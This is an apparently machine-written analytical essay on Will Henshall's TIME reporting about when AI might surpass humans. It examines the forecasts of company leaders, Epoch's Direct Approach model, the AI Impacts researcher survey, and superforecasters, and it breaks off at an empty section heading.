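# Will Henshall's TIME Reporting on When AI Might Surpass Humans

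## What Henshall reported and how the disagreement was presented

*When Might AI Outsmart Us? It Depends Who You Ask* is an article by Will Henshall, published in TIME on 19 January 2024. It compares predictions of how soon artificial intelligence might match, and then surpass, humans at every kind of task. The predictions came from people who run AI companies, a research group's mathematical model, a large survey of AI researchers, and a panel of people with unusually good forecasting records. They ranged from the mid-2020s to 2070.

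TIME lists Henshall as an editorial fellow who covers technology, mainly AI. Two of his other pieces relate to the same question: *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (2 August 2023) and *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (5 June 2024), a profile of Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch.

### Dates and probabilities

Henshall uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do any task a human can. Other people define it differently, and those differences matter a good deal when their forecasts are listed together.

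A careful forecast of AGI gives, for each future year, a probability that AGI will exist by then. The probability rises over time, and the median year is when it reaches 50%. The median is a useful summary, but it leaves out how widely the forecast is spread. The surveyed researchers' pooled forecast had a median year of 2047, but it also gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2027. Two people can share a median year even if one is confident that AGI will arrive in the 2040s and the other thinks it could come next year or next century. The median year doesn't show which of them is right, which matters to anyone deciding whether to prepare for AGI by 2030.

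### The article in order

Henshall opens with a failed prediction from 1960, when Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and later a Nobel laureate in economics, said that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He then cites Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind, who estimates a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Henshall admits it is tempting to see Legg's forecast as the same kind of mistake.

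Simon is a good opening example but a selective one, because not all early AI forecasts were brash. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that in 1972 Michie polled the audience of a lecture series at University College London, and most of them thought human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. That forecast, which implied 2022 at the earliest, has held up rather well.

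After Legg, Henshall adds similarly short estimates from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and describes the stakes as human extinction, according to some warnings, or the end of human labor. He then turns to the scaling hypothesis, the view that training AI with ever more computing power and data, plus modest technical advances, will lead to AGI. He starts with an early version from 1997, when the computer scientist Hans Moravec argued that cheap hardware would match the human brain in the 2020s. But estimates of the brain's computing power range from about a trillion to more than a quintillion operations per second, a millionfold difference, and training a modern system takes far more computation than running it. Henshall then presents Epoch's model, which uses measured scaling trends instead of comparisons with the brain, as the more sophisticated version.

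Henshall next covers a survey of researchers run by a project called AI Impacts, and then turns to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. He lists three median years together under the heading "Who's right?"

| Forecast | Event | An earlier point on the curve | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's model | Transformative AI: a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution | 10% by 2025 | 2033 |
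| AI Impacts' survey of researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% by 2027 | 2047 |
| 31 superforecasters | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030 | 2070 |

The company leaders have dropped out by this point. Henshall counts three approaches, and theirs isn't one of them.

The table also gives dates for three different events. It is fair to treat the researchers' event as AGI, because *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey in the series, explains that the definition was meant to capture what people call "human-level AI" or "general AI". Epoch's event, transformative AI, is harder to equate with AGI. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, told Henshall that transformative AI is probably harder to achieve than AGI, and that this probably explains most of the gap between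 the model and people like Legg. If he is right, the model's date for AGI would be earlier than 2033, and the gap between it and the researchers' date would be more than the 14 years shown.

Henshall interviewed Besiroglu, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, and Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the superforecasters' tournament. His written sources include Epoch's posts on its model, the AI Impacts preprint, the tournament report, OpenAI's work on scaling, Moravec's paper, and earlier interviews with the company leaders. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, is not among the sources, though it is easy to misremember it as one because people often cite it alongside these forecasts.

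Two of Henshall's figures differ slightly from the published survey. He reports that 1,712 researchers answered the main question and that 89% were worried about deepfakes, while the results page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives 1,714 and 86%. Neither difference affects the argument.

### The bar exam

Henshall gives one concrete example of rapid progress, the Uniform Bar Exam, a test for prospective lawyers in the United States. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, scored 213 out of 400, in the bottom 10% of human test-takers. GPT-4, which OpenAI developed months later, scored 298, in the top 10%.

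The claim that GPT-4 scored near the 90th percentile on the bar exam has not held up well. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found that GPT-4 reaches that percentile only when compared with people who took the Illinois exam in February. Most of them had already failed in July, and repeat takers score much lower. GPT-4 scores around the 68th percentile among July takers. Martínez estimated that it scores at the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, which most resemble a lawyer's work, it scored around the 15th percentile among those who passed. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the essay score because the graders had neither the official rubric nor the official training.

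The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to a news report in VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. That report seems to date from 2023, so the dispute was probably public when Henshall wrote, although the paper's journal version came out two months after his TIME article.

This hurts the example less than one might think, because Martínez also lowered the estimate for GPT-3.5, to about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers. A jump from the 2nd percentile to the 62nd within months is still very fast, and speed was the point Henshall wanted to make. But the example no longer supports the suggestion that GPT-4 was already better than nine in ten aspiring lawyers.

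### Sorting the forecasters

Other outlets reported the same survey as a single number. VentureBeat's headline, for example, gave a 50% chance of AI beating humans at all tasks in 20 years. Henshall did better by presenting the survey alongside competing forecasts, which shows readers that experts haven't agreed on a year.

But sorting forecasters into groups hides the disagreement within each group. Henshall calls the company leaders "outliers", and they are compared with the average researcher. Yet 10% of the researchers who answered, about 170 of some 1,700 people, thought AGI at least as likely as not by 2030. Many people who don't run AI firms therefore share Legg's view. At the other end, 18% of the researchers expected AGI only after 2100. Forecasts also varied within Epoch. In the June 2024 profile, Henshall reports that Sevilla stressed that his colleagues' personal predictions for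 transformative AI ranged from a decade away to a century.

Henshall presents each group's view and then gives a reason to doubt it. The leaders disagree with the researchers. The researchers are experts, and experts as a group forecast badly. The superforecasters have a good record, but only on questions about the near future. Henshall does not side with any of them.

The case against experts rests on research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts between 1984 and 2003, mostly about politics and economics. Henshall reports that the forecasts were often no better than chance, and that the more famous experts tended to do worse. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the same study as having about 29,000 predictions. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that Tetlock asked participants to rate three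 possible outcomes for each event, which probably accounts for the difference, since 82,361 divided by three is roughly 27,500.

The phrase "no better than chance" needs qualifying. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain that reviewers have often exaggerated how badly the experts did. They say the original study showed that experts had trouble beating well-informed people from other fields and simple extrapolation from past rates, not that they were as bad as chimps throwing darts. The study also did not test people at their best, because Tetlock had promised participants anonymity and their reputations were therefore not at stake.

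Its main questions looked one to five years ahead. The evidence on longer horizons is limited and mixed. When Tetlock and his co-authors reviewed a small set of forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead, they found that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. No one knows whether AI is more like nuclear proliferation or border changes in this respect.

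So Tetlock's work is weaker evidence against AI researchers' forecasts than the article makes it look. Still, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who ran the survey, don't really dispute the criticism. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they cite Tetlock and grant that their respondents, as far as they know, have no special skill at forecasting. They argue only that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are poor, and that researchers at least know the technology.

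Karger told Henshall that it is unclear whether the superforecasters' accuracy extends beyond about two years. They may have earned the title on even shorter forecasts. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions in the government tournament that produced them generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, far short of the decades involved in a question about 2070.

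### Why they disagree

Henshall leaves the explanation to Grace, who gave three reasons. One is whether current methods are enough, given more computing power, more data and a few adjustments to the algorithms. People's answers depend partly on how impressed they are by existing systems. Henshall illustrates the two poles with a Microsoft paper that saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared such claims to calling the first monkey up a tree a step toward the moon. (Dreyfus died in 2017, so he can't have had GPT-4 in mind.)

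Another reason for the disagreement is that, even if the methods work, nobody knows how far off the goal is or whether something, such as a shortage of training data, will get in the way first. Grace's last reason is that people differ, because of temperament as much as evidence, in their general sense of how much and how fast the world changes. People who work in AI are often comfortable with the idea that their inventions could transform everything, while most other people find it unrealistic.

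This last reason seems the most important and the hardest to do anything about. New AI systems will eventually show whether current methods stall, but they are much less likely to persuade someone who thinks that predictions of upheaval are nearly always wrong, at least until the upheaval is under way. Grace's list leaves out the more mundane reason that the forecasters were answering different questions.

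Henshall gives sceptics little room in the January article. He spends one sentence on Dreyfus and another on unnamed researchers who doubt that language models reason. He also includes the objection that Russell Crowe did not become a better mathematician by playing one more convincingly, but he attributes it to no one in particular and has Epoch's researchers answer it. No living, named sceptic explains why AGI might be a century away, although nearly a fifth of the surveyed researchers thought it would take until after 2100. The June 2024 profile is somewhat better, because Henshall contrasts Altman with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who said human-level AI would take a long time. LeCun is a useful case because he worked at a large AI company and still disagreed with the other companies' leaders. The LeCun interview that Henshall cites came out on the same day as the January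 article, so he probably could not have used it there.

### From uncertainty to policy

The article ends with Grace's recommendation that governments and companies prepare now, because a tenth of the researchers think AI might do any human task by 2030 and many of them worry about the consequences. Grace calls for safety research, mandatory safety testing, and coordination between the companies and countries that build powerful systems.

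The 10% here is the share of researchers who gave AGI even odds or better by 2030, not a 10% chance of AGI by 2030. The two are related, because if a tenth of respondents put at least 50% on an event, they alone add at least five percentage points to the average probability. But the survey also has a more direct estimate of that probability, a pooled 10% chance by 2027.

Grace's argument depends on the chance of early AGI being too large to ignore, and on AGI causing serious harm if it comes and nobody is ready. It also depends on preparations taking years, so that waiting for clearer signs would mean starting too late, and on their being worth making even if AGI turns out to be fifty years away. AGI by 2030 does not have to be likely, just as people have reason to insure houses that will probably never burn down. Nor do the forecasters have to agree, or anyone have to work out which of them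 is right, so the argument can follow an article in which Henshall does not choose between them.

The median respondent put a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The chance of AI surpassing humans early is less well supported, because the argument Henshall presents relies on the tenth of experts with the earliest forecasts, just after he tells readers that experts forecast poorly. One can reply that if experts are unreliable, everyone should be less sure of any date, which doesn't rule out early ones. That seems right, but someone who trusts the superforecasters' 1% by 2030 has much less reason to hurry and has to base the case on the size of the harm.

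The downside of preparing too early depends on the measure. Safety research wins support easily: Grace and colleagues found that 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize it more, far more than the tenth who expected AGI soon. Mandatory testing and international agreements are more burdensome and bind people who don't want them, so it matters much more for these measures whether the correct forecast is 2033 or 2070.

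## Company leaders' predictions and Epoch's model

Henshall took the three leaders' predictions from existing public interviews. The original predictions are each more specific than his one-line versions, and none of the leaders was predicting exactly what he defines as AGI.

### What the leaders predicted

Legg's forecast is the oldest. In 2011, he told the blogging site LessWrong that there were even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He told TIME for a 2023 profile that he had settled on this forecast more than two decades earlier, when he was a software engineer and had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In the profile, AGI means AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can, so physical work doesn't count.

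Legg has since split the target in two. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gives even odds that "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, will arrive by 2028. He expects full AGI, which could do everything human minds can do, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, three to six years later. His date has not changed in over two decades, but what he expects by then may have. His forecast is the same if he always meant an ordinary person's abilities, but has moved into the 2030s if he meant the best that humans can do. The forecast period has not ended, and a miss in 2028 would not refute a forecast of 50%.

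Henshall simplifies Amodei's prediction more than the other leaders'. He reports that in August 2023 Amodei expected "human-level" AI could be two to three years away. The phrase came from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked Amodei in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* when something "kind of human level" might arrive. Amodei answered that it depended on the threshold. He said a model that comes across as a generally well-educated human over an hour or so of conversation could be two or three years away. He added that such a model might not be able to take over most AI research, seriously change the economy or threaten humanity's existence, and that it was less clear when those things might happen. He also assumed that nobody would slow the work down for safety reasons.

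Patel asked why a machine that could pass for an educated person wouldn't replace one at work. Amodei answered that AI research needs something that can speed up the thousand best experts, which takes more than being better than the average person at every task. He added that companies take time to fit even a good tool into the way they work. Henshall attached Amodei's date to the wrong event, but he did not misrepresent Amodei's general outlook, since Amodei had said a few minutes earlier that he suspected all the thresholds would come within a few years.

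That period ended in August 2026. Some months earlier, in a second interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel said that Amodei had been right about the hour-long conversation. But Patel also said he felt unsatisfied, because he had assumed that a system like that could automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei said he did not believe "we're basically at AGI".

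Amodei now talks about a higher target, a "country of geniuses in a data center", with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel laureates. In 2024 his hunch was that this would arrive in 2026, maybe 2027. In the second interview he put the odds at 90% within ten years and roughly even within one to three. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that it was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. That is about a year later than his 2024 hunch, within the margin he had allowed.

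Altman's "four or five years" is a paraphrase from a magazine profile, *CEO of the Year 2023* (Bajekal, 2023). In the profile, AGI means a system that surpasses humans in most regards. This is more demanding than matching humans but covers fewer tasks than Henshall's definition. Altman said only that AGI *could* arrive in that time and gave no probability. The period ends between December 2027 and December 2028.

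Altman's later statements are mostly about superintelligence and the "singularity", a point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his blog, he wrote that the takeoff had already started and that he expected systems that produce novel insights in 2026. ABC News published *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* in July 2026. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in December he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity". The two claims seem to conflict, but as Sanders notes, the singularity has no agreed threshold, whereas Amodei's modest test of an hour of conversation could be checked.

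### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

The obvious reason to discount these forecasts is that the people making them have a financial stake in AI. OpenAI made equity a standard part of staff pay, and Bajekal reports that some long-serving employees thought this encouraged people to maximize the company's valuation. Amodei (2024) acknowledged the problem in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Explaining why he usually talks about risks, he wrote that AI companies praising AI can sound like propagandists, and that too much "talking your book" (promoting what you already own) is bad for the soul.

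Money can't explain every prediction, though. Legg reached his forecast years before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, so he had no AI company to promote at the time. People who doubt scaling have interests too. Booth (2024), in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, points out that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, was running a start-up with less computing power than its rivals when he said that gains from bigger models had plateaued.

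Selection seems to bias company leaders' predictions more than greed does. The people who start companies to build AGI are those who think it is close, and they hire others who can accept the idea. Legg used to tell job applicants how soon AGI might come, partly to see how they reacted, because he valued people who were comfortable thinking that far ahead. So when a company's staff agree that AGI is near, their agreement adds little independent evidence. Leaders selected this way would be outliers among experts even if none of them exaggerated.

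The reason to credit company leaders' predictions is that they see unreleased models and internal trends. But Amodei told Patel in 2023 that these trends predict a model's average error very precisely and are much worse at predicting when a particular ability will appear. He compared this to the difference between forecasting the climate and forecasting one day's weather. AGI consists of many particular abilities, so inside knowledge is less help in predicting when it will arrive than in predicting the next model's test scores.

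The record since then is mixed. In late 2024 Sevilla spoke to people at OpenAI and Anthropic and got the impression that they had expected AI to be able to write a PhD thesis by then. But insiders at the two companies were right in the larger dispute at the time, over whether progress was slowing. News outlets were reporting diminishing returns from scaling, and the critic Gary Marcus told Booth that the field seemed stuck. Amodei expected scaling to continue, and Altman posted that "there is no wall". Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures. In fairness to Marcus, the speed-up came with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and not just from making older kinds of models bigger.

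A company's spending might be better evidence of its leader's beliefs than his interviews, but outsiders can't infer from Anthropic's spending how firmly Amodei believes his own dates. Patel asked him why, if a country of geniuses is a year or two away, Anthropic doesn't buy every chip available. Amodei reasonably replied that Anthropic has to commit to data centers a year or two ahead, and that it would go bankrupt if it bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and took in $800 billion. He was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it.

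### Compute, data and algorithms

The leaders are confident mainly because of scaling. Henshall had laid out the evidence for scaling in his August 2023 article, which covers three inputs.

The first is compute. Training the Perceptron Mark I, a neural network from 1957 that could tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right, took about 700,000 operations. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 21 septillion (2.1 × 10²⁵). That is roughly one doubling a year for 66 years. Growth sped up around 2010. According to Sevilla, developers realized then that bigger models did not bring the diminishing returns everyone expected. They started spending far more on training, which cost over $100 million for GPT-4.

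For data, Henshall compares the Perceptron's six examples with about a billion for LLaMa, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The LLaMa figure is about a thousand times too low, since Meta said it trained the model on at least a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but the correct figure strengthens his case.

Epoch found that every nine months, algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling the compute budget, equivalent to multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. Henshall adds that most of this progress had gone into using less compute, and that developers could focus more on using less data if data ran short.

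All of these numbers measure inputs to AI systems. Predicting AGI from them requires assuming that abilities will keep improving as the inputs grow, and nobody has a good theory of why they should. Amodei told Patel that scaling is "almost entirely an empirical fact". He thought it very unlikely to stop but could not explain why it works.

Henshall's article also reports a prediction from a paper by Epoch's researchers that developers would run out of high-quality language data by 2026. The companies were not very worried, and Amodei put the chance that a lack of data would interrupt scaling at about 10%. Sevilla, too, thought that developers would find a way around the problem. In a 2024 revision of the paper, Epoch changed the date to between 2026 and 2032.

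Sevilla's optimism has held up better than the date. In November 2024 Ege Erdil, then a senior researcher at Epoch, told Booth that good data was especially scarce in reasoning and mathematics. Yet the acceleration Epoch measured in 2026 was concentrated in mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in those fields, so developers can train models by trial and error without needing people to write more solutions. The shortage may still matter in fields where answers are harder to check.

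### How the Direct Approach works

Epoch's model, the Direct Approach, uses scaling trends to estimate when AI might surpass humans. As Henshall explains, it assumes that if an AI can produce a certain kind of text as well as the people who write it, it can do the work of producing that text. By this reasoning, an AI that can write flawless scientific papers can replace scientists. The model then estimates how much compute that would take.

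A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its error is larger when it gives a low probability to the word a person actually wrote. Some error is unavoidable, because human writing is partly unpredictable. Scaling laws describe how the rest, the excess error, shrinks as compute grows.

The excess error also determines how long the model could fool a judge. An ideal judge, who knows how likely a human and the model each are to write any given word, gets a little evidence from every word about which of them wrote the text. If the excess error halves, each word gives half as much evidence, and the judge needs twice as much text. So one can pick a length, such as a whole scientific paper, and calculate the compute a model would need to go undetected for that long. Projections of spending, chip prices and algorithms then give the year when somebody could afford that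 compute.

If the best current model had an excess error of 0.1 per word, measured in natural logarithms (the numbers here are invented), each word would multiply the judge's odds of being right by about 1.1. The judge would need ln(20) ÷ 0.1, or about 30 words, to go from even odds to 20 to 1. For the judge to need 300 words, the excess error would have to fall to 0.01.

If each hundredfold increase in compute halves the excess, cutting it to a tenth takes 3.3 halvings, or about 4 million times more compute. If developers use four times more compute each year, and better algorithms contribute the factor of 2.5 from above, effective compute grows tenfold a year. The 300-word model is then between six and seven years away. A model that lasts 3,000 words takes twice as long.

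In the example, the date depends heavily on the required length. Each tenfold increase in length delays it by more than six years, and nobody knows whether an AI would have to write a convincing page or a convincing book to replace a scientist. Epoch's calculation uses ranges instead of the example's single numbers, so it produces a spread of dates around a median of 2033. Transformative AI did not arrive by the end of 2025, which was the likely outcome under the model, since it gave only a 10% chance of arrival by then. Taking this into account moves the median only slightly, to the year by which the model originally gave a 55% chance.

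### Imitation and reasoning

Epoch's researchers say the Russell Crowe objection is based on a misunderstanding of how language models work. They say larger models learn to reason like humans instead of just copying them superficially.

They seem to be right about the analogy, at least. Crowe had a script, but a model that passed Epoch's test would have to write new mathematics at such length and so well that a well-informed judge could not tell it from a mathematician's. An actor who could do that would be a mathematician. Amodei made a similar point when he told Patel that a model has to get the sum right to predict the next word after "two plus two equals".

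Amodei also worried that the most important words in a program or proof may be rare and so contribute little to the average error, although he doubted this would prove decisive. A model could then greatly reduce its error by mastering style and still get the crucial step wrong. If so, Epoch's date is too early, because a judge might need much less text than the average error suggests to identify the model's output.

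Other considerations suggest the date is too late. An AI that wrote much better papers than any human would fail the test, since a judge could easily pick them out. The model's scaling laws also describe learning to predict text, whereas much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for reaching a goal. Patel said in 2026 that no public scaling law covers reinforcement learning. Given errors in both directions, 2033 is best read as the result of one reasonable set of assumptions.

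### What Epoch's researchers believed

Besiroglu told Henshall that Epoch's staff tended to expect slower progress than the model suggested. Henshall's June 2024 profile of Sevilla says staff predictions ranged from a decade to a century away. This is a corrected figure, as Henshall had first put the earliest prediction at one year away.

Before the correction, the earliest staff prediction was given as one year away, which put the model's median well within the range of staff opinion. The corrected figure is a decade, so apparently nobody at Epoch expected transformative AI before about 2034, a year after the model's median.

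It wasn't dishonest for Epoch to expect a later date than its model gave. A model's result depends on its assumptions, and its builders can doubt those assumptions or know of obstacles they left out. But Henshall's comparison of median years therefore puts the result of a calculation beside other people's opinions, such as the surveyed researchers' 2047.

Epoch seems to have since stopped using the Direct Approach. Its 2026 study of acceleration does not use the method or give a date for transformative AI. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to scores on capability tests and checked how well each predicted later results. On the three measures that sped up, two separate straight lines predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times faster than other models.

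### Two forecasts from November 2026

People who follow these trends closely still disagree. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All of its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. That same month, Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

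The gap is smaller than those years suggest, because full automation is a more distant milestone than replacing AI researchers. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029. That is much closer to the AI Futures Project's question, and his probability is perhaps a third to a half of theirs, even with an extra year allowed. The disagreement is real, but Erdil is hardly a sceptic, since most people would find a 20% chance of this within about two years alarming.

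The main question is how much AI can speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project relies mostly on an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one lab. If so, better AI makes research faster, which produces better AI sooner. At the start of 2026, Amodei described the early stage of such a loop to Patel, guessing that coding models were making work 15–20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

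Whether this turns into an explosion depends on the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, even infinitely fast programmers would only double the pace. Amodei acknowledged this limit and expected developers to remove the bottlenecks one by one. Erdil's remarks to Booth in 2024 suggest a slower process. He said that every tenfold increase in scale requires new innovations, though he did not think this would slow AI progress overall. Patel asked why the leading companies keep overtaking each other every few months if the best coding model really helped its owner build the next one. Amodei answered that the advantage had only just become large enough to notice.

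Epoch's results give some support to both forecasts. Progress accelerated, but mostly in mathematics and programming, and one of the four measures showed no acceleration. Unlike most jobs, AI research involves a lot of programming and many results that a computer can score, so it is one of the likelier places for a feedback loop to start. The AI Futures Project therefore has a better case about AI research than about the rest of the economy, and someone could accept its 2027 date for AI researchers and still think Erdil is about right on full automation.

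## The AI Impacts survey of researchers

Epoch calculated its date, whereas AI Impacts got 2047 by surveying researchers. Their answers depended heavily on how AI Impacts phrased the question, and a nearly identical question in the same survey gave 2116.

### Who answered

In October 2023, AI Impacts tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI research conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in a leading journal (JMLR). It found email addresses for 20,066 authors, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. Grace and colleagues first tested payment by offering $50 to a random twentieth of the list and nothing to another twentieth. The group offered payment replied substantially more often, so Grace and colleagues extended the offer to everyone.

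Each respondent got a random subset of the survey's questions, including questions about four tasks from a list of 39 that AI might learn to do. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes. Random assignment keeps each smaller group representative of all the respondents, so if two large groups get different wordings of a question and give very different answers, the wording is almost certainly the cause.

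### How the answers became 2047

The 2047 figure is for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the survey's term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

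Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to estimate that person's probability for every other year. They then took the mean of the 1,714 curves at each year. The resulting curve crosses 50% in 2047.

Henshall attributes this date to "the median expert", which isn't quite right. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 30% and 30%. The mean is 50%, so a survey of these three would report 2047 as its median year, even though the middle researcher thinks HLMI will probably take longer.

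*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis that AI Impacts published in December 2024, gives the actual median answers, which depend on how the question was asked. Half the respondents were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Their median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, or 2043. The other half were asked for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their median answer for 40 years, or 2063, was 50%.

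The averaged curves differ in the same way. The average curve crosses 50% after 17 years, in 2040, for people who were asked for years, and after 34 years, in 2057, for people who were asked for probabilities. The 875 people in the first group and 837 in the second add up to the 1,712 respondents in Henshall's article, so his figure probably comes from this comparison.

The 2016 and 2022 surveys had the same pattern, so it isn't a fluke. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate and give them equal weight. Asking for the year when HLMI becomes 50% likely may encourage people to assume that such a year exists and isn't absurdly far away, while asking about the next ten years may make it easy to answer "probably not". The 2047 estimate is a compromise between two dates 17 years apart, and that gap comes from how the question was asked rather than from what anyone knows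 about AI.

### Every task or every occupation

Another 774 respondents answered a question about the "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Like the HLMI respondents, they were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Their average forecast gives FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the 50% date for HLMI. Henshall's article omits this result.

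The order of these dates makes little sense. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, or only slightly later if combining tasks is difficult.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they list some possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people answering the FAOL question may have allowed for wars and other disasters.
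- The FAOL question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name one of the last jobs that machines would be able to take over. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.
- People may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- They may have ignored the instruction and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone.

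Disruption seems the least likely explanation for the 69-year gap, since respondents would have to think a catastrophe for science was very probable. Some outside evidence supports the last explanation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question told respondents not to consider deployment. If forecasting specialists can misread the definition, respondents hurrying through a survey probably can too.

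Asking respondents to name a job that would be hard to automate may also have mattered. The most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Researchers apparently thought that work like their own would be among the last to be automated. Epoch's later measurements showed that AI progress was about to accelerate most in mathematics and programming.

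The year 2116 also poorly describes what respondents believed. Adamczewski found that the probabilities individuals gave for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, so few respondents held a view close to an average of about 50%.

The survey provides a little evidence that 2047 is the better of the two dates. It asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress in each area continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, or 2042, which is close to the HLMI date and far from 2116. But this is a rough check, because human-level performance in one area, such as speech recognition, is much less than human-level performance at everything.

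### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of one question and combines them, giving each equal weight. His curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

His main reason for combining them is that readers will remember one number whatever the researchers do, and publishing two lets people choose the one that suits them. To see which one they chose, he looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Seven articles is a small sample, but Henshall's article fits the pattern.

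Adamczewski also changed how the individual forecasts are aggregated, taking the median of people's probabilities for each year instead of the mean. In the example of the three researchers, this gives 30% instead of 50%. He has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement, and says he chose it only for convenience, because taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. He is moderately confident about combining the questions.

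Adamczewski also used more flexible curves. The original curves were gamma distributions, which have two adjustable parameters and so can't always pass through three points. Some fitted badly. When one person gave a 90% chance by a certain year, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The new curves match every answer exactly, but they make almost no difference to the combined result because the original errors mostly cancelled out in the average.

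His doubts about the median matter more for the early and late dates than for 2073. He says the original method and his own give very similar median years for HLMI and FAOL taken separately, so the move from 2047 to 2073 must come mostly from including FAOL. But taking the median does push back early dates, such as the original method's 20% chance of HLMI by 2031, because a minority who think AI is coming soon have little effect on the median.

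The mean seems more appropriate for Grace's argument about preparing early. If a tenth of experts are nearly sure that something will happen soon and the rest are nearly sure it won't, the median probability is close to zero. A government would be foolish to plan on that basis unless it had reason to think the tenth were wrong.

It is also unclear whether FAOL deserves half the weight. If respondents misread it as a question about adoption, combining it with HLMI adds an error to the forecast rather than averaging one out. But leaving it out discards hundreds of answers because they look strange, and nobody has shown that the HLMI answers are right. If Henshall's table had used 2073 instead of 2047, researchers and superforecasters would have been only three years apart, and readers would have thought the two groups roughly agreed.

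Adamczewski's least controversial recommendation is to show how much respondents disagree. In his combined data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. He asks people who need a short summary to give two points on the curve, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, rather than a single year.

### Grace's replies to critics

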